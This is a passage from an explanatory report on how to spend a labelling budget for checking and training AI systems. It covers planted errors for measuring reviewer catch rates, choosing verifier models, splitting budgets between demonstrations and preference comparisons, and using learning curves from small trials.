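so effort no longer depends on how accurate the AI is. If 10% of tasks contain planted errors, a $480 bonus again leads the reviewer to catch 80% of errors. But the reviewer earns it on only 8% of tasks, so the expected cost is about $38 per task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%.

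Someone also has to prepare the planted errors, and checking them takes review time without improving the dataset. With 1,000 checks, a 10% rate leaves 900 for real labels. A lower rate uses less review time but needs larger bonuses for the same effort. For example, suppose the team wants to estimate an average as precisely as possible, pays a fixed $60 per task plus a $240 bonus, and can make planted errors for free. The best rate in the model is then about one task in five, and reviewers catch 78% of errors at that rate.

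The planted errors also have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them without checking anything else. The team can reuse past AI mistakes that people have corrected, which are realistic but limited in number. It can also make new errors by changing correct labels, but these have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes.

In simulations with survey and protein data, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80%. But the simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions exactly and responded only to money and effort. The simulations don't cover salaried programmers who might check carefully out of professional pride or skim because of other deadlines.

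Planted errors are useful even without a bonus, because they measure the catch rate. If the programmers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. If they also correct 280 real errors in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 400 real errors. Comparing catch rates early and late in the day would show whether fatigue matters. All of this assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

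### Choosing a reviewer

The reviewer who does a task best alone is not always the best choice to check someone else's work. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives a counterexample, using language models as the reviewers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly when working alone. Each then reviewed another model's answers, 786 of which were right.

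| Reviewer | Right answers alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 fixed slightly more errors but left the answers worse than they were before review. It fixed 46% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones. By the formula at the start of this section, its reviews help only when an answer has at least a 25% chance of being wrong. For GPT-5.4-mini, the cut-off is about 16%. The original model was wrong 21% of the time, so only GPT-5.4-mini's reviews improved the answers. Human reviewers may behave differently, but their reviews also help only if they fix more answers than they spoil. The team should therefore test reviewers on the task they will do, with the AI's label visible.

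Such a test needs correct answers only for items where the candidates disagree, and it can stop once the remaining items could not change which candidate scores best. In Bui and Mai's main experiment, a method that chose the most useful items to check needed about 223 correct answers to find the best candidate. That candidate was 2.9 percentage points more accurate on new questions than the reviewer that scored best on its own. On a set of numerical reports, choosing this way made no difference to accuracy.

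Checking only the disagreements can't show whether any of the options is good enough. In Bui and Mai's study of 48 electricity forecasts, two options disagreed on five, and checking those five proved that the options were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each option had got only eight right.

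## How exact must the split be, and can a small trial find it?

The last-dollar rule gives a single best split, but a team that misses it by only a few hours usually loses very little, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that split. In the first section's example, an even split cut faulty changes by 13.4 points instead of 14.1, and it would need about 11% more hours to match the best split.

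### How wide is the good range?

Wang and colleagues, whose computing cost estimates appear in the first section, measured this for a budget divided between two stages of training. The model first learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, and then goes through reinforcement learning, mostly with DPO on pairs of answers. They spent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget on demonstrations, with up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the four tasks were mathematics, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful answers.

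They call a split near-optimal if

score ≥ (1 − ε) × best score

where ε is the tolerance. The width of the range is the distance between the lowest and highest shares that qualify. Suppose the five splits score 60, 74, 80, 76 and 70. With a 10% tolerance, every score of at least 72 qualifies, so the range runs from 25% to 75% and covers half of the possible splits.

On most tasks, splits across 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best result. This acceptable range was generally wider for larger models, but Wang and colleagues warn that a percentage tolerance allows a bigger loss as scores rise, from 4 points at a best score of 40 to 8 points at a best score of 80. When they allowed every model size the same loss in points, the acceptable range still mostly widened with size for the Qwen models. For Llama on mathematics, only one of the five splits qualified at 8 billion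 parameters.

A 10% tolerance can also be too loose. If the best split gives an AI reviewer 95% accuracy, a split that gives 85.5% is still within the tolerance, even though the reviewer makes almost three times as many mistakes. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 2.0 before this training and about 2.3 after it. A score of 2.07 would be within the tolerance, with less than a quarter of the improvement.

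*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) makes the split look far more important. On three of the same four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. The two findings are compatible because learning curves flatten. Suppose the best split gives 80% accuracy (20% error) and a poor one gives 72% (28% error), just inside the 10% tolerance. If error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, the poor split needs 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8 times as many labels to reach 80%, so it wastes most of the budget despite its near-optimal accuracy.

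The best split also changed with the budget. With fewer than 1,000 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues got the best results from demonstrations alone. With larger budgets, it was usually better to spend more on comparisons, but spending nothing on demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and comparisons alone didn't teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

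The relative prices of demonstrations and comparisons also affect which splits work well. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a human comparison. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that, after some initial demonstrations, comparisons were the better buy at most ratios. Wang and colleagues found that the range of good splits widened as demonstrations became more expensive. When they measured the budget in computing time, a comparison used about twice as much as a demonstration, and the range for mathematics shrank to a single split for the smallest model.

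### Exact labels or comparisons?

The form of a label is also a spending choice when the goal is measurement. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a team that has two AI models' scores for every example. For each one, it can buy an exact human score, buy a cheaper judgment of which AI score is closer to the truth, or buy nothing. If a comparison costs 1 and an exact label costs ρ, the constraint is

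ρ × exact labels + comparisons ≤ budget

An exact label also settles the comparison, so the team never pays for both.

Comparisons can't replace exact labels entirely. Suppose the AI models score a request's politeness at 14 and 16, and a person says that 14 is closer. The true score could be 14.5, 10 or 3. Dong and colleagues proved that if exact labels contain any relevant information that comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of exact labels approaches zero.

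Whether comparisons are worth buying at all depends on their price and on how much they add. Let g be the information a comparison adds to the AI scores, as a share of what an exact label adds. If the team picks examples at random and uses the best possible estimator, it should buy some comparisons when

ρ > 1/g

If a comparison adds a quarter as much as an exact label, exact labels must cost more than four times as much. With plentiful AI scores, Dong and colleagues' formula makes the variance proportional to

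(1 − g)/(exact labels) + g/(exact labels + comparisons)

Suppose g is 0.5, ρ is 10 and the budget is 1,200. The team could buy 120 exact labels, or 100 exact labels and 200 comparisons. The mixture has 20% less variance than the exact labels alone. If g is 0.25, comparisons still pass the test, but the best mixture reduces the variance by only 4%.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness on a scale from 1 to 25. They used AI scores from GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model to help estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". The method gave the narrowest confidence intervals when it chose which requests received each kind of label. A version that chose only the number of each kind came second, exact labels combined with AI scores came third, and exact labels alone came last. The intervals contained the right value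 about 90% of the time, as intended.

Two features of the experiment favour comparisons. Dong and colleagues derived the comparisons from the human ratings instead of asking anyone to compare the scores, so the comparisons contained no additional mistakes. They also set the price of an exact label at 20 to 200 times that of a comparison. At a price ratio of 2, a comparison would have to add more than half as much as an exact label to be better value. The method also needs a pilot batch to estimate g. The experiment used 1,000 exact labels for this, which didn't count towards the budget or contribute to the final estimate.

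### Trying out splits on a smaller model

Wang and colleagues propose a trial for choosing how much to spend on demonstrations. They train the smallest model in the family on all five splits, find the range of splits that score within 5% or 10% of the best, and use the middle of that range for the large model. In their experiments, the chosen split scored within 5% of the best on the larger model in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

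An even split is a riskier default than a split carried over from the small model. Across three combinations of task and model family, the even split met the 5% tolerance in only 20% to 60% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the carried-over splits. It met a 10% tolerance in 70% to 100% of cases.

But the trial saves computing power, not labels. The computing costs only about $2, but to test all five splits at a budget of 10,000 examples, a team needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, twice as many labels as it planned to buy. The method therefore suits a team that already has data for a similar task.

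Other evidence on small models is mixed. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models can rank datasets in the wrong order for larger models, but lower learning rates raised the rank correlation with larger models above 0.92. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models' predictions tracked large models' predictions even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing, though the match was weaker on one reading task.

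### A trial with few labels

A team without existing data has to learn from the labels it buys. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect both cheap and expert labels for a small random set of examples.
2. Estimate the cheap labels' error rate and look for patterns in the mistakes.
3. Fit a learning curve for each kind of label.
4. Spend the next batch on the kind with the largest predicted gain per dollar.
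5. Measure the result, refit the curves and repeat.

Suppose the programmers want to train an AI reviewer. The numbers in this example are invented. They quickly review 440 random changes, which takes 110 hours, and also thoroughly review 40 of those, which takes another 80 hours. The company also has 2,000 old changes whose faults are now known, and these can serve as a test set without further review.

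The two reviews disagree on 10 of the 40 changes. If the thorough reviews are right, the quick ones have an error rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 41%. By the effective-sample-size formula, a quick review is worth 0.25 clean labels, but the value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.56. A thorough review takes eight times as long, so quick reviews break even if each is worth about 0.125 clean labels. Because that value falls inside the range, forty changes are too few to settle the choice this way.

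The pattern of mistakes is clearer. Seven of the ten are among the nine changes that affect user permissions, and three are among the other 31. Chance alone would produce a concentration this strong about once in 5,000 trials. The programmers noticed the pattern only after seeing the mistakes, so they should confirm it on new changes. If it holds, more quick reviews of permission changes won't help.

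To see what each kind of label adds, the team retrains the AI reviewer with some of the labels left out. This takes computing time but no new reviews.

| Changes with quick reviews only | Changes with thorough reviews | Error on old changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 22.0% |
| 200 | 40 | 20.8% |
| 400 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 22.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 26.0% |

The learning-curve formula from the second section gives 18 + 40/√n for quick reviews and 14 + 38/√n for thorough ones, in percentage points. Another 100 hours would allow 400 quick reviews, for a predicted gain of 0.6 points, or 50 thorough reviews, for a predicted gain of 2.0 points, so the team spends the hours on thorough reviews.

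The error falls to 18.6%, not the predicted 18.0%. After refitting, the team predicts that another 100 hours of thorough reviews would lower the error by only about half a point, close to the predicted gain from quick reviews. The split of the next batch therefore matters much less. The team has spent 290 hours, and all the labels remain useful for training.

This trial is practical because the programmers don't have to label the test set. With 2,000 test changes, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the programmers had to label it, 100 thorough reviews would take 200 hours and give a standard error of 4 points, larger than most of the differences in the table.

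### How well do short curves predict long ones?

Using early results to decide when to stop labelling is an old idea, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) traces through machine translation and medicine. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) says that predictions made this way vary in accuracy, and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere.

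One reason is that extrapolation magnifies measurement error, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains. A prediction from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights grow as the prediction moves away from the data. Suppose the team already knows the floor and has measured the error at 100, 200 and 400 labels. The part of the error above the floor follows a straight line on logarithmic scales. A prediction for 800 labels has about 1.5 times the standard error of a single measurement, and one for 3,200 labels has about 2.9 times. Both standard errors are larger if the team also has to estimate the floor. This is a good reason to buy labels in batches and refit the curve after each batch.

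Some learning curves also have shapes that are hard to fit. Yan, Mohr and Viering (*LCDB 1.1*, 2025) trained 28 kinds of model on hundreds of tabular datasets. In about 14% of the curves, performance got worse at some point as data was added, or returns didn't diminish steadily, though up to 5 percentage points of that could be false alarms. Typical fitting errors were more than ten times as large on these curves. The problem affected 28% of curves for simple neural networks and 1.5% for decision trees. Choosing the best model from small samples was less reliable when curves crossed often. Yan and colleagues also point out that extrapolation often fails to beat picking the model with the best result so far.

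A more flexible formula can fit small trials better but predict large ones worse. The curves in the worked example fit their three points perfectly only because the formula has three unknowns. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) studied the pretraining of language models, where developers use small runs to decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. As the formula went from two to five parameters, its error on the small runs fell from 4.7% to 2.1%, but its error on large models first fell and then rose. An exponent that governs the best division was 0.67 when fitted to the small runs and 0.48 when fitted to all the runs.

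Results for fine-tuning and medical images are more encouraging. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), the slope of the learning curve at 50 chest X-rays strongly correlated with the level where performance eventually flattened.

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, predict the learning curve from 32 labels, without any fine-tuning. They choose examples on which the model has low confidence and calculate how each label would change the model's parameters. If the changes point in similar directions, learning from one example should help with the others, so the task should need fewer labels. On 30 tasks, their estimate of the curve's average height, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by 0.086 on average. They measure the number of labels on a logarithmic scale, so for a curve with an average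 height of 0.6, an error of that size could turn an estimate of about 1,400 labels into 900 or 2,000. That would still be useful to a team that doesn't know whether it needs hundreds of labels or thousands.

### When a trial misleads

Trials are least reliable at small budgets, where teams would most like to use them. Wang and colleagues excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were noisy and the ranking of the splits kept changing. A small trial can also give a clear answer that is wrong for the full budget. Given Raghavendra and colleagues' results, a trial with 500 examples would probably favour spending everything on demonstrations, which would be a poor plan for 15,000. Je and Raffel found tasks on which performance barely changed at first and then rose sharply. A team that stopped when the curve looked flat would miss the later gains.

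Rare failures may not appear in the trial. If 0.5% of changes contain a particular security hole, there is an 82% chance that none of the 40 changes with both kinds of review contains it. The team would then learn nothing about whether quick reviews catch it. The learning curves wouldn't help much either, because missing every such hole adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The same problem arose in the adaptive audits described earlier, where a few identical early answers could make a task look settled. For rare but serious failures, the team has to search for examples or plant them, and measure the results separately from the average.

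A trial's results can also go out of date. The studies above used fixed datasets, but a coding agent may improve while people are still labelling its work. Suppose a new version makes only subtle mistakes, and the error rate of quick reviews rises from 25% to 40%. If those errors are random, each quick review is now worth 0.04 clean labels instead of 0.25, so the old split may be badly wrong. After every major update, the programmers should give a new random sample both kinds of review before they buy the next batch.
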